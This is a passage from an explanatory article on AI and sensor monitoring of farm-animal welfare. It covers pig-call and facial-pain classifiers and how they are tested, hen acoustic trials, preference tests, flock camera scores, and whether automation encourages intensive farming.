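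The most consistent difference was that calls from positive situations were shorter, among both low grunts and high squeals. Valence accounted for 27% to 30% of the variation in length. Other signs were less helpful. In positive situations, for example, the energy of low calls shifted towards higher frequencies, while the energy of high calls shifted towards lower ones. *Advances in Audio Classification and Artificial Intelligence for Respiratory Health and Welfare*, a 2026 review, simplifies these results by describing positive calls as shorter and lower-pitched.

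A farm monitor wouldn't have to rely on one call. Briefer and colleagues cite an earlier study suggesting that about ten calls could bring the accuracy of a simple positive-or-negative judgement close to 100%. The arithmetic supports this if the errors are independent: a classifier that gets 75% of single calls right would get the majority right in about 97% of groups of eleven. But calls from one pig share the same voice, room and microphone, so if the echo of a bare pen misleads the software on one call, it will probably mislead it on the others.

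### Testing on pigs the software has not met

In August 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Crossmodal Fusion for Classification of Animal Behavior* (Yaghoubi and Haselbeck, 2026) made it clearer how much the random split matters. Yaghoubi and Haselbeck trained new networks on 6,887 of the published pig recordings to identify which of 17 situations each recording came from. One type of network was right 86.0% of the time with a random split, but 58.8% of the time when tested on pigs held out of training.

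The two test sets differed, and the second lacked four of the 17 situations, so the 27-point fall is only a rough measure. It still suggests that much of the apparent skill came from recognising individual pigs, or the pens and days associated with them. Even the lower figure may be too high, because about a third of the recordings had no usable pig identity. Yaghoubi and Haselbeck put all of these into training, and some may have come from the test pigs. The same six recording teams supplied the training and test calls, so the study didn't show how the network would perform on a farm outside its training data.

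These results are compatible with the 91.5% for valence, because naming a situation is harder than classifying its valence. For example, the network often confused restraint with castration and isolation, but all three are negative, so these mistakes wouldn't count as errors in classifying valence.

Lefèvre, Sypherd and Briefer (2025) ran a stricter test of valence in *Machine learning algorithms can predict emotional valence across ungulate vocalizations*, with 3,181 calls from cows, sheep, goats, pigs, wild boars, horses and Przewalski's horses. They included only contact calls, which animals use to stay in touch, and left out situations of extreme fear or distress, so that the software couldn't succeed just by detecting arousal. No animal had calls in both the training and the test set.

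The software was right about 89.5% of the test calls. Negative calls made up 81% of them, so the detailed results are more informative:

| | Software: positive | Software: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive | 126 | 42 | 168 |
| Labelled negative | 53 | 683 | 736 |

The classifier recognised 93% of the negative calls but only 75% of the positive ones, and when it labelled a call positive it was right 70% of the time. A farmer could trust such a system more to detect distress than to certify contentment. Separate classifiers for each species did best on pigs, at 99.9%. The recordings came from the group's own earlier studies, and all except the goat recordings were Swiss, so this is not external validation either.

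### Faces and pain

A grimace scale is a list of facial changes that tend to appear when an animal is in pain, such as narrowed eyes, a tense muzzle or a change in ear position. A trained person scores each change and adds up the scores. *How facial expressions reveal acute pain in domestic animals* (Mota-Rojas, Whittaker and colleagues, 2025) reviews these scales as a diagnostic tool for vets.

Software for reading animals' faces began with laboratory mice. *Faces of time*, a 2025 history of the field, describes a 2018 system, trained on more than 5,700 images, that was 94% accurate at judging whether a mouse was in pain. Its scores correlated with people's scores at 0.75, so the two sets shared a little over half their variation.

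Results for farm animals vary more. *Clinical interpretation of body language and behavioral modifications to recognize pain*, a 2025 review, reports 60% accuracy for software that used video of goats' faces to judge whether they were in pain. Random guessing would have scored 50% if half the goats were in pain. The causes of pain ranged from castration and breast surgery to dental cleaning, so some goats in the painful group may have been fairly comfortable. In cows, facial software recognised painful conditions, including lameness and mastitis, with an average precision of 83%. The same review reports that software has outperformed human experts at recognising pain in sheep's faces.

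The software's design also affects accuracy, especially when there are few images to learn from. *Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Neurology*, a 2026 review, reports about 77% accuracy for software that measured the positions of points on cats' faces, against about 65% for networks that processed the whole picture. *3D Weighted Geometric Graph Neural Networks for Sheep Facial Pain Assessment* (2026) argues that judging a sheep's pain requires examining every part of its face, whereas most earlier software analyzed the face or body as a whole.

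Pain studies have one advantage over mood studies because researchers often know what caused the pain. One team caused mild pain in cows with capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, and software detected it with 82% accuracy from restlessness and reduced cud-chewing. The team knew which cows had received capsaicin, so it didn't have to guess from their behaviour which ones were in pain. Researchers also know the cause of pain after an operation, but the animal has been through anaesthesia and handling too, so software may detect grogginess in its face instead of pain.

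As in lameness detection, labels based on people's scores have a weakness, which is that observers can disagree. *AI for One Welfare* (2025), a paper on the role of welfare scientists in developing these systems, lists ear position among the signs on which observers agree poorly. Most grimace scales include the ears.

### The feeling behind the label

Briefer and colleagues state that they assigned valence labels by "intuitive inference". They labelled a situation negative if it would reduce a wild animal's chances of surviving or breeding and pigs avoid it, and positive if it would improve those chances and pigs approach it.

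Labelling calls by the situation they were made in is sensible, and hardly anyone would dispute that castration is negative. But this rule assigns the same feeling to every call from one situation. Nursing is good for piglets in general, though a piglet that has just lost its place at the udder is probably not enjoying it. Piglets may also huddle because they are cold. Briefer and colleagues found that the network grouped some calls with those of the opposite valence, and suggested that they might have labelled these calls wrongly.

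Wrong labels also distort test scores. Suppose calls are labelled by the pig's situation, and in one call out of ten the pig feels the opposite of what its situation suggests. Software that detected feelings perfectly would score 90%, while software that detected only situations would score 100%. Developers who chose the higher-scoring software would choose the one that ignores how the pig feels.

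Software can also predict the label without detecting the situation itself:

- The place or recording team may give the answer away. Two teams recorded reunions, and the network separated those calls into clusters. Briefer and colleagues couldn't tell whether the pigs had called differently or the background noise had differed, though a further analysis suggested that noise had probably not affected the classification.
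- Age may do the same. The team set the boundary between low and high calls at 2,414 hertz for pigs up to 25 days old and at 896 hertz for pigs of 85 days or more, because older pigs have deeper voices. Farmers castrate piglets when they are very young, and only older pigs go to slaughter. Software could therefore learn that a certain kind of deep voice usually goes with a bad label.
- Housing has a sound of its own. The network that Yaghoubi and Haselbeck tested recognised calls from barren pens well. They attribute this to the grunts, which is plausible, but a pen without straw also echoes more.

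In a harder test, researchers would train the software on suckling, reunion, isolation and restraint, then test it on situations left out of the training, such as feeding and fighting, in different buildings. Software that had learned something common to unpleasant experiences would do better than software that had only memorised how isolation sounds. The training labels would still come from people's ideas about what pigs enjoy.

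Asking people to judge the calls by ear doesn't remove the problem. *Dark Triad Traits Affect the Perception of Emotions in Animal Calls* played piglet calls from four situations to human listeners and asked how intense and how satisfied the calls sounded. The ratings depended partly on the listener's personality. Predefined categories also limit what software can detect. *Embryonic exposure to valproic acid influences chick vocalizations* (2026) warns that software trained on fixed types of chick call fails to describe calls that fit none of them.

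### Noble Foods and the "Happy-o-Meter"

In August 2026, Noble Foods, a large British egg company, announced a two-year trial of acoustic monitoring. Microphones will record sound in a free-range hen house in East Yorkshire and in one of the company's barn units, where hens live loose indoors. According to FarmingUK's *AI trial listens for early welfare warnings in laying hens* (2026), software will look for patterns in the hens' calls and activity, and researchers will examine whether changes in these could give early warning of problems with behaviour, health or the environment. The technology companies AgriSound and Aviasenze are partners in the project, which Innovate UK is funding.

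The team has nicknamed the system the "Happy-o-Meter". Emily Marshall, the company's agriculture sustainability manager, told FarmingUK that it should give insight into "the lived experience of the bird". The partners' stated aim for the trial is, rightly, more modest. They want to establish whether the system gives reliable and useful information at all. In Food Manufacture's *Noble Foods tests ‘Happy-o-Meter’ for hen welfare* (2026), Marshall promises to share the evidence and be honest about what works.

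Neither article describes what the team will compare the sounds with. If a change in sound precedes a rise in deaths or a fall in egg production, that would show that the system can warn of losses, but to show that it measures happiness, the team would need some independent sign of how the hens feel. With one free-range house and one barn unit, the team also can't tell whether a difference in sound comes from the type of housing or from the fans, the breed or the age of the flock. The hens in a house are usually about the same age, so a change in sound over the months may just mean that they are getting older.

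Food Manufacture describes the trial as the first of its kind in the British egg sector, but FeedNavigator's *Can sound waves and egg data hatch a new era* (2024) reports that a similar project, FLOCKWISE, had already received an Innovate UK grant to combine sound with data on egg quality. Computer Weekly reported that FLOCKWISE could lead to 1.7 billion more eggs in Britain, along with more birds and less labour. Heather Sanders of Aviasenze calls chicken welfare both an ethical responsibility and a driver of productivity. A public funder and an egg company may well want the same warning of disease as the hens would, but they have less reason to pay for a system that reports that a productive flock is unhappy.

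### Checks that stand in for an answer

Since a hen can't confirm a reading, researchers look for other evidence that would turn out differently if the reading were wrong.

The clearest check for pain, in a face as in a gait, is to give a painkiller and see whether the score falls. Some animals should get a dummy injection, because a score may fall simply as the animal calms down, and some healthy animals should get the drug, because it may change their faces or movements too. Suppose a facial pain score for sheep runs from 0 to 10, with these invented results:

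| | Before | After painkiller | After dummy injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep with foot rot | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Sound sheep | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

Among the sheep with foot rot, those given the painkiller end up scoring 2 points lower than those given the dummy. The difference is 0.5 points among the sound sheep, which can't be due to pain relief. The remaining 1.5 points or so probably reflect pain. If the drug lowered the scores of both kinds of sheep equally, the score might be measuring drowsiness.

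A score that stays the same doesn't rule out pain, since the drug may not have worked. An anti-inflammatory drug can also bring down a fever, so an improved score may mean the animal feels less ill in general. The test works only for pain, since no injection reliably relieves a pig's boredom.

A laboratory can measure stress hormones without interpreting a face, but Dawkins points out that they also rise when animals get food, voluntary exercise or a sexual partner. They therefore indicate how aroused an animal is more than whether it feels good or bad. Eye temperature has the same defect, since it fell both when farmers confined cows in a metal crush to trim their feet and when cows received especially tasty food. Hormone readings are useful for a call classifier mainly when researchers already know that the situation is unpleasant and want to know how strongly the animal is reacting.

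Judgement-bias tests are meant to measure mood. A pig might first learn that a low tone means a treat behind a hatch and a high tone means something unpleasant. Once it reliably approaches after the low tone and stays away after the high one, researchers play tones in between. A pig that approaches after a middle tone is treating an ambiguous signal as good news, as a cheerful person might. The idea comes from research on people, who tend to interpret ambiguous events more negatively when they are anxious or depressed.

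A judgement-bias test comes closer to asking the animal than a hormone test does, but a hungry pig may approach more often without being any happier. Pigs can also learn that the middle tones never bring a treat, which makes the test less useful each time it is repeated. Training takes days, and the most frightened animals may be the ones that fail to learn and are left out of the results. The experiments on pigs in barren pens disagreed about whether these pigs were more pessimistic. The test could help check a call monitor's average over several days, but it is little help in interpreting a single squeal.

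Another check is whether different signs agree. Lefèvre and colleagues had better labels than the 2022 pig study because they considered the animals' posture and movement as well as the situation, and for domestic species they added physiological measures. Agreement helps only if the signs could be wrong independently of each other. Heart rate, hormones and loud calls all rise with arousal, so they will agree whether a pig is terrified or about to be fed.

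Disagreement between measures can be just as informative. *Distress calls as social stressors affecting chicken welfare* (2026) describes an experiment in which young chickens grew up hearing distress calls or a comparably noisy sound. When the researchers later isolated the birds, the continuously exposed group showed the greatest rise in comb temperature, a sign of acute stress, while the calling rate fell steeply in all three experimental groups. The researchers suggest that this fall might indicate helplessness. A monitor that counted distress calls would have recorded it as an improvement.

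Findings after death don't depend on how anyone interprets a call, and a slaughterhouse can collect them from every animal. *Non-Invasive Human-Free Diagnosis Methods for Assessing Pig Welfare at Abattoirs*, a 2025 review, reports that cameras recognised healthy lungs with a specificity of 95.5% and 99.4% in studies of pneumonia-like damage, and detected pleurisy, an inflammation around the lungs, with a sensitivity of 92%. Pigs' ears show whether other pigs have bitten them. *Detecting ear lesions in slaughtered pigs through open-source convolutional neural networks* describes software trained on 3,140 pictures, which needed a separate category for damage caused by the slaughter process itself.

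Like foot lesions in lame cows, these findings show injury and disease, which account for only part of how an animal feels. A frightened or bored pig may have healthy lungs and undamaged ears. The findings also come too late to help the pig, and they rarely show when it was ill. They are most useful for checking whether a farm's monitors missed disease or biting across a whole batch.

### Healthy, and having what they want

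Dawkins proposes a simpler way to judge welfare, which is to ask whether an animal is in good physical health and has what it wants. Most of what farm sensors already measure concerns health. Researchers can investigate what a pig wants by testing what it will choose, work for or try to escape from, without having to establish what it feels.

This changes where the labels for a call classifier come from. Researchers would first run experiments to find out what pigs want and what they avoid. They would then record pigs with and without those things and look for signs that reliably differ. Only signs that pass this test would go into the software. Stress hormones would fail it, and chicks' distress calls would probably pass. Dawkins thinks pig grunts might pass one day, if machine learning can find distinctions that people miss or combine the grunts with other behaviour.

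The proposal doesn't require researchers to settle what a pig's experience is like, which makes it attractive to people who doubt that anyone can. It also corrects the assumption that animals want whatever is natural, since being chased by a predator is natural but no animal chooses it. People who speak for animals in design decisions could cite choice experiments instead of relying on their own sense of what a hen would like.

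The two halves of Dawkins's definition can conflict, and it includes no rule for weighing them. In Berckmans's trials, for example, restricting broilers' feed lowered their mortality but may have left them hungry.

### How hard will a cow push?

The simplest way to learn what an animal wants is to offer it two things and record which it picks. In an experiment Dawkins cites, broiler chickens could rest on traditional bar perches or on flat platforms. They spent much more time on the platforms, especially as they grew older and heavier and found it harder to balance on a bar.

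A choice test shows which option an animal prefers but not how strongly it wants that option. A demand test measures this by making the animal work for it. McConnachie and colleagues (2018) trained dairy cows to push open a weighted gate to reach a motorised brush that they could rub against, then made the gate heavier until the cows gave up. The cows pushed as hard for the brush as for fresh feed, which is a useful comparison because cows clearly want feed.

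Some demand tests record how use falls as the cost rises. Economists call this elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in use ÷ percentage change in cost

Suppose that a researcher doubles the weight on a gate from 20 to 40 kilograms, with these invented results:

| What is behind the gate | Visits a day at 20 kg | Visits a day at 40 kg | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh feed | 10 | 10 | 0 |
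| Brush | 8 | 7 | −0.125 |
| Empty pen | 6 | 2 | −0.67 |

When the gate is twice as heavy, the cow visits the brush nearly as often but gives up most visits to the empty pen. At 20 kilograms, the number of visits alone would have made the empty pen look almost as important as the brush. The empty pen is an essential comparison because a cow may push a gate out of curiosity or just to get away from the herd.

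### Objections to asking

One objection is that animals, like Fraser's Labrador, choose what they want now even if it is bad for them later. Dawkins answers with the first half of the definition, by which an animal that gets what it wants but falls ill isn't faring well. This deals with wants that damage the body, but it doesn't help a farmer weigh a small risk to an animal's health against a large pleasure.

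Wanting something is also different from liking it. An animal may work hard to reach something and then get little pleasure from it, as people do with cigarettes. Watching what it does afterwards helps, because an animal that was merely curious will soon stop coming back. But one that keeps returning might still be driven by a craving.

How an animal was raised also affects what it chooses. A hen that has only known a cage may avoid an open yard at first because it is unfamiliar, and a pig that has never had straw may not work to get it. Researchers can give animals time to get used to both options and repeat the test as they age. If the hen still prefers the cage after several weeks, her preference is better evidence, although her early life may have permanently limited what she can enjoy. Tests should therefore include animals raised in different conditions, and a farm should not use the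 preferences of animals reared in bare pens to justify more bare pens.

The most serious objection to choice tests in farming is that a choice among poor options shows only which is least bad. A sow who prefers a rubber mat to bare concrete may still badly want to lie in straw. Demand tests partly answer this, because a sow who will push only a light weight to reach the mat evidently doesn't value it much. But researchers still have to think of offering straw, because neither kind of test can measure an animal's desire for something it is never offered.

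### Measuring choices all day

Choice experiments used to depend on people watching animals or reviewing hours of video, so most were short and small. Cameras and position tags can track animals' locations for weeks. Dawkins argues that this tracking would answer several of the objections to choice experiments, because researchers could see how choices change between day and night, with age and with experience.

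One simple measure of preference divides the share of time animals spend in an area by the share of the floor it covers. If platforms cover 10% of a chicken house and the birds spend 25% of their time on them, the ratio is 2.5. A ratio of 1 would suggest the birds are indifferent. The measure works best for places where animals rest. A hen spends only a short time each day in a nest box but may be desperate to reach it, so time alone would make the nest look unimportant. Crowding can also mislead, because stronger birds may keep weaker ones off a platform.

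Farms could also use sensors to run demand tests. A gate that identifies each cow by her tag could get slightly harder to open each day, while software records how hard she pushes to reach a brush or a softer bed. Some cows might stop pushing because their feet are sore, so the results would need checking against lameness scores. Animals could also control some of their surroundings directly. Dawkins cites a system in which animals set their own lighting level, which lets them act on a preference without anyone having to interpret a call.

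Animals can show their preferences through choices only if the farm offers them options, and most options cost money. A pig can't show a camera that it wants straw unless part of the pen has straw. The farmer has to pay for the straw before finding out how much the pigs would use it.

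## Automated sheds: does monitoring lead to more crowding?

Muyuan, the world's largest pork producer, has 13 multi-storey pig buildings on one site in central China, according to Xinhua's *A glimpse of pig-breeding center in China's Zhengzhou* (2026). Each has six floors, and the site holds 56,000 smart devices, Xinhua's Korean service (2026) reports. Pigs travel by lift. Automatic systems measure their growth, adjust their feed to their weight and control the air, while robots patrol day and night for signs of illness. Lim's *How pork giant Muyuan Group deploys AI* (2026) reports that Gao Tong, Muyuan's president, told a conference that the company has more than 3.3 million devices across its farms and handles more than 80 million pigs a year.

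China Daily's *AI tech modernizes pig farm operations* (2026) describes a similar robot that patrols a pig farm in Yancheng, in eastern China. When the pigs in a pen eat less for three days in a row, the software has their temperatures rechecked, compares the results with their water intake and may warn of a respiratory infection. If one pig in a pen of 20 stopped eating, the pen's intake would fall by only about 5%, so a system that relied on this sign would probably miss that pig.

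Hens are monitored in a similar way. CCTV's *智慧养殖大有可为* (2026), a Chinese state television report, shows a farm in Fuqing that keeps 600,000 caged hens in 12 dimly lit sheds. A robot goes from cage to cage to detect sick hens and those that lay few or no eggs. More than 150 of these robots are in use on over 90 Chinese farms. CCTV doesn't report what happens to the hens the robots identify, but a poor layer is more likely to be slaughtered than treated.

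Such farms need few people. At a beef feedlot in Inner Mongolia, 20 people look after up to 10,000 cattle, according to People's Daily Online's *20 people, 10,000 cattle* (2026).

Climate control does the most for the animals from hour to hour. An ordinary thermostat starts the fans once the air is too warm. Newer systems forecast temperature, humidity and gas levels an hour or two ahead and adjust the fans early. Strong ventilation clears the ammonia from droppings but can chill the birds, so the systems also have to balance air quality against warmth. *Climate-smart precision poultry farming*, a review of 34 papers on chicken houses, reports that these systems keep the temperature within half a degree of the target, while thermostats let it swing by two to four degrees.

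### How a camera scores a flock

Nobody can follow 18,800 chickens one by one on video, so researchers measure the movement of the flock. They use optical flow, which is the speed at which patterns of light and dark shift between video frames. Donnelly, Ellwood and colleagues (2026), in *Increased activity in broiler chickens is associated with better feed conversion*, applied it to 34 flocks on a commercial farm in the south-eastern United States:

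1. Two ceiling cameras in each house filmed patches of floor three metres wide.
2. Software divided each frame into 1,200 blocks and estimated how fast the image was moving in each block, four times a second.
3. It summarised the 1,200 speeds as four numbers: the mean, the variance (how much the speeds differ), the skew (how lopsided their distribution is) and the kurtosis (how far the extreme values stand out).
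4. It combined these over 12 daytime hours and both cameras, which gave four numbers per house per day.

Broilers, chickens raised for meat, spend up to 90% of their time sitting, so most image blocks show almost no movement. If 10 blocks in 100 contain movement at one speed and the rest are still, the speeds have a skew of 2.7 and a kurtosis of 8.1. If only 5 blocks contain movement at that speed, the mean halves, the skew rises to 4.1 and the kurtosis rises to 18.1. A high kurtosis suggests that walking birds have become rare.

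Donnelly and colleagues compared each flock's lifetime scores with its mortality and its feed conversion, the weight of feed used per unit of chicken sold. Lower feed conversion is better for the farmer.

| Optical flow measure | Correlation with mortality | Correlation with feed conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| Variance | −0.26 | 0.13 |
| Skew | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Kurtosis | 0.45 | 0.60 |

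Only the correlations for skew and kurtosis were statistically significant. Flocks in which few birds walked lost more birds, but kurtosis accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in mortality. Earlier research also linked optical flow to the birds' health. *Active walking in broiler chickens* reports that flocks that moved more had better walkers, based on people's scores of a sample of birds. *Modern Technologies for Improving Broiler Production and Welfare* reports correlations of almost 0.6 between optical flow and hock burn, a skin injury common in birds that sit for long periods on litter. Some of these predictions worked from day 15 of the birds' lives, early enough for a farmer to intervene.

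### What the flock score hides

Optical flow measures movement without tracking which bird is moving, so a bird that cannot stand looks the same as one that is resting. In one group of 100 birds, every bird might walk for 10% of the time. In another group of 100, 20 birds might be too lame to walk while the other 80 walk for 12.5% of the time. About ten birds would be walking at any moment in each group, so the mean, skew and kurtosis of the optical flow would be the same.

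Small numbers of suffering birds are also hard to detect in a large flock. If 188 birds in a flock of 18,800 stopped walking, total movement would fall by only about 1%. The cameras filmed only about 1% of the floor, or roughly 200 birds at a time, so most lame birds would have been out of view.

These flocks lost an average of 9.6% of their birds, about 1,800 per house, and the worst flock lost 17.4%. A farmer can use a flock score to decide which of four houses to walk through first, but someone still has to find the lame birds inside.

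### Tags that injured the birds

Fitting each chicken with a location tag would show which birds never move. Tuyttens and colleagues report that when researchers tried this with radio tags, the harness soon changed the birds' behaviour and later injured them. Redesigning the harness solved both problems, but red mites, which feed on birds' blood, then colonised the harness and the tag's casing, and the chickens needed frequent treatment.

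The three problems appeared at different times, so a trial of a few days would have found only the first. Tuyttens and colleagues recommend testing devices over long periods on commercial farms, making them as small and light as possible, and using a few sensors that each serve several purposes.

Equipment can also affect animals that don't wear it. On several Dutch dairy farms, cows began to crowd together and avoid part of the barn. They stood more and spent less time lying, drinking and eating. A comparison with unaffected herds found that the problem was more common on farms with milking robots, new barns and a history of checking for stray voltage (electricity leaking into the barn's metalwork). Stray voltage is a plausible cause, but farmers often check for it because their cows are already behaving oddly, so the checks may be a result of the problem.

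### Why cameras favour bare floors

A camera can record individual animals without touching them, but its software has to separate each animal from the background, which is easier when the background is plain. Straw can hide a pig's legs, and when a pig throws straw around, the software may mistake the straw's movement for the pig's. A platform or hut hides whatever is underneath it.

Tuyttens and colleagues worry that farms will adapt housing to the cameras at the expense of the animals. If adding straw made lameness alerts less reliable, a farmer would have a reason to remove it, even if the pigs were better off with it. The best lighting for cameras may also differ from the best lighting for the animals. Tuyttens and colleagues add that one camera covers more animals when they live in a single large group, which favours large groups.

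They don't cite a farm that removed bedding to suit a camera, so this is a reasonable prediction rather than an observed harm. Developers can also reduce the pressure to remove bedding by training their software on footage from pens with straw. Farmers and retailers could insist on this by first deciding what housing the animals need, then asking sellers to show how well the system works in it. If a system is 95% accurate on bare slats and 80% accurate on straw, that is a reason to improve the system, not to remove the straw.

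### When the equipment fails

Dust, moisture and ammonia make chicken houses hard on electronics. *Climate-smart precision poultry farming* reports that some sensors foul or lose calibration within three to six months. Donnelly and colleagues' study also had faulty equipment. It covered four houses over 12 production cycles, or up to 48 flocks, but only 34 flocks had usable records.

A ventilation failure can kill a flock, because a closed house full of heavy birds warms quickly when the fans stop and the birds have no way out. Power cuts are the most obvious danger, but a drifting sensor is harder to notice. If an ammonia sensor reads too low, the software may slow the fans while the screen shows healthy air. The birds breathe the ammonia, and nobody discovers the mistake until a second sensor gives a different reading or a person walks in and smells the gas.

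People matter most when equipment breaks down, and highly automated farms employ few of them. Tuyttens and colleagues warn that large, understaffed farms may have no adequate plan for a breakdown, and that farmers often can't repair the equipment themselves. They cite a 2014 study of Danish pig and cattle farms that identified technology breakdown as a risk factor for neglect. They recommend an alarm that reports the loss of power or internet connection, an emergency generator, and a supplier who can be reached at night, all of which cost little compared with losing a flock.

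### The intensification argument

Intensification means keeping more animals per worker or per square metre to raise output or cut cost. Tuyttens and colleagues argue that monitoring may encourage it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Monitoring reduces the labour needed per animal.
2. It pays best on large farms.
3. Farms that buy it therefore grow, or keep their animals more densely.
4. Welfare falls as a result.

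Each step has some evidence behind it, nearly all from dairy farms.

In a survey of 512 Dutch dairy farms, those with sensors used fewer hours of labour per cow, according to *Characterization of Dutch dairy farms using sensor systems for cow management* (2015). But the sensor farms with ordinary milking parlours also had more cows, and large herds generally need less labour per cow, so the survey doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the sensors.

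Monitoring can even add work. Dairy Herd Management's *The Cost of Missing Sick Fresh Cows* reports a study of newly calved cows in which automated health monitoring increased labour and the number of treatments but still improved cash flow. According to Bovine Veterinarian, the gain came from finding and treating illness that people would otherwise have missed. Monitoring saves labour when it replaces watching the animals, but any extra care it leads to uses up some or all of that saving.

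Large farms clearly buy more sensors, mostly because they can spread the cost over more animals. In the 2019 survey of dairies in Cremona, 73.8% of farms with larger herds had automated heat detection, against 20.9% of those with smaller herds, according to *A Survey of Italian Dairy Farmers' Propensity for Precision Livestock Farming Tools*. *Climate-smart precision poultry farming* puts the cost of hardware at more than $15,000 a unit. If one unit serves one house, that is about 80 cents per bird in a house of 18,800 and $7.50 per bird in a house of 2,000.

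The claim that monitoring leads to larger herds is the weakest step in the argument. Tuyttens and colleagues expect competition to push farmers into using the time they save to keep more animals, partly to repay the cost of the equipment. That is plausible, but herd growth did not differ between Dutch farms with and without sensors. The Dutch finding is weak evidence against the argument, though, because EU milk quotas may have limited herd growth until 2015.

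Cause and effect are also hard to separate because farms rarely buy sensors alone. *Effect of sensor systems for cow management on milk production* (2015) followed 414 Dutch farms and found that 96% of those with ordinary parlours had invested in sensors together with another major change, such as a new barn. If the herd then grew, the barn was probably more responsible than the sensors. Muyuan's president describes growth leading to monitoring, because the company's size makes the technology necessary. Monitoring can also lead to growth, since sensors that a company buys to manage one huge farm make the next one easier to build.

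A farm can also grow without crowding its animals if it builds more space. In *A survey of Australian dairy farmers to investigate animal welfare risks*, Beggs, Fisher and colleagues (2015) found that, among 863 farms, larger herds had higher stocking densities and more animals per worker, but this too is a correlation.

### A law that rewards low mortality with more birds

European law on broilers links climate control to crowding more directly than any of these surveys. The basic limit is 33 kg of live chicken per square metre. A European Parliament summary explains that farms may go up to 39 kg if they meet extra conditions, and up to 42 kg if they meet further ones. Under the EU's *Council Directive 2007/43/EC* (2007), the first set of conditions includes ventilation that keeps heat and ammonia within limits, and records of the alarm and backup systems. One condition for the highest density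 is that at least seven consecutive flocks in a house had a mortality rate below

1% + 0.06% × age at slaughter in days

For birds slaughtered at 42 days, the limit is 3.52%.

A house with 1,500 square metres of floor can hold 19,800 birds weighing 2.5 kg each at 33 kg per square metre, and 25,200 at 42 kg. A farmer whose new climate system brings mortality below the limit could legally add 5,400 birds, which would help pay for the system but leave each bird with 21% less space.

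The directive's reasoning has some basis. It cites a scientific committee that found crowding does less harm where the indoor climate is good, and a high death rate is strong evidence that something is wrong. The mortality limit also excludes some farms. None of the 34 American flocks studied by Donnelly and colleagues would have met it, since the lowest mortality in any flock was 5.6%, against a limit of about 4.1% at 52 days. But a cool, well-ventilated house can still be too crowded for the birds to walk about, and a lame bird that survives to slaughter doesn't raise the mortality rate.

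### Do animals fare worse on large farms?

A link between farm size and harm isn't enough to establish the fourth step, because large farms differ from small ones in many other ways. Tuyttens and colleagues cite studies in which mortality and infectious disease generally rose with herd size. *Farm size and animal welfare* (2016), a review of more than 150 publications, found little evidence of a simple relationship between size and welfare. Larger farms had more difficulty providing outdoor access but could afford more specialised health care for their animals.

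Individual studies give conflicting results on whether welfare is worse on larger farms. In *Assessment of Welfare Problems in Finnish Cattle and Pig Farms*, inspectors found breaches of welfare rules on 27.7% of small cattle farms and 19.8% of large ones. *Assessment of reproductive challenges and nutritional practices on Pennsylvania sow farms* found that farms with more sows reported more piglet deaths before weaning. However, the Pennsylvania percentages are consistent with a group of only four farms with 200 sows or more, and small farms may count dead piglets less carefully.

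In *Opinion of Belgian Egg Farmers on Hen Welfare*, farmers' reports implied that mortality in aviaries, where hens move between several levels, was 4.25% on a farm with 10,000 hens and 4.64% on one with 30,000. Mortality was 5.8% in furnished cages and 2.5% in floor housing, a difference more than eight times as large. If that pattern held elsewhere, a regulator trying to reduce hen deaths would do better to look at housing than at the number of birds.

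A herd's growth may be more harmful than its size. *A retrospective cross-sectional study of Irish national dairy calf mortality data* found higher calf mortality in herds that had expanded. It suggests that this is because disease spreads more easily when more calves share the same space, each calf gets less attention, and many farms adapted old sheds instead of building new ones. Monitoring could make up for some of the lost attention, but it wouldn't give calves more room or drier bedding.

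The intensification argument is therefore most useful as a warning about how farms use the savings. A farm that saves on labour can improve its animals' lives by spending some of the money on space and bedding, but it will probably make them worse if it uses the money to put more animals in old sheds.

### Monitoring better housing

Monitoring could also make it easier to keep animals in better conditions. Caged hens are easy to inspect because each bird stays in a known place, but sick birds are hard to spot among thousands of loose hens moving around. A camera or microphone that warned when hens were piling on top of each other could remove one practical objection to cage-free housing. Farmers will need such help if the EU carries out its plan to phase out cages. Noble Foods is already testing microphones in a free-range house.

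The market currently favours very large indoor farms, because companies that can afford hundreds of robots tend to own them. The robot in Fuqing, for example, moves along rows of cages. For outdoor systems, Tuyttens and colleagues point to practical problems such as missing internet connections and power supplies, large areas to cover and a high cost per animal. They recommend developing equipment specifically for small and outdoor farms, which would probably need public money because the market is smaller.

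Researchers can also use cameras to test farmers' assumptions about welfare improvements. Donnelly and colleagues found that broiler flocks in which more birds walked used less feed per kilogram of chicken sold. Many farmers fear the opposite, that perches, huts and brighter light will waste feed by making birds walk more. The finding is consistent with the claim that welfare and efficiency go together. One reason for it is that a bird that dies late has eaten feed but produced nothing to sell.

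Healthy birds walk more, though, so activity may be a sign of a good flock rather than its cause. The researchers also couldn't control how the farm combined changes to the lighting and the number of huts, so they couldn't tell which changes helped. All the birds were one breed on one farm. The result is still useful for negotiating with a sceptical farmer because it comes from commercial houses rather than small experimental pens.

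Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who studies animal sentience, described the same choice to vets at the London Vet Show, using automated battery farms in China as an example. He asked whether the technology enables kinds of farming that people should not want at all (Simpson, 2025, *Vets at risk of being bypassed by AI use on farms*). Birch thought it could either make the most intensive farms more profitable or improve welfare, depending on decisions people make now.

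### What happened after farms installed monitoring

The maker of the Yancheng robot told China Daily that disease had fallen by 30% and labour by about 30%, and that pigs reached slaughter weight five to seven days sooner. Muyuan's president said that mortality and antibiotic use had fallen, but gave no figures. Neither company described a comparison group, so better vaccines, a milder winter or new buildings could explain some or all of these improvements.

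Very few field trials have measured mortality, disease or antibiotic use before and after monitoring was installed, with similar farms for comparison. *Climate-smart precision poultry farming* reports better growth and feed conversion in houses with AI climate control, but it draws mostly on pilots and experiments and acknowledges that it can't establish cause. In 2022, Tuyttens and colleagues also described the evidence of large welfare benefits on commercial farms as scant.

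The Dutch study of 414 farms comes closest to what is needed because it used records from 2003 to 2013 and included farms that never bought sensors. It measured udder health by the milk's somatic cell count. After investing in sensors, farms with milking robots had average counts 12,000 cells per millilitre higher, while farms with ordinary parlours and mastitis sensors had counts 10,000 lower. Sensors for detecting heat didn't improve fertility. The researchers concluded that farms should expect to gain more from lower labour costs than from healthier cows. A related study of 217 Dutch farms, cited by Pfrombeck (2025), found no average change in productivity after farms bought sensors. Sensors have improved since then and newer systems may do better, but that would need to be shown.

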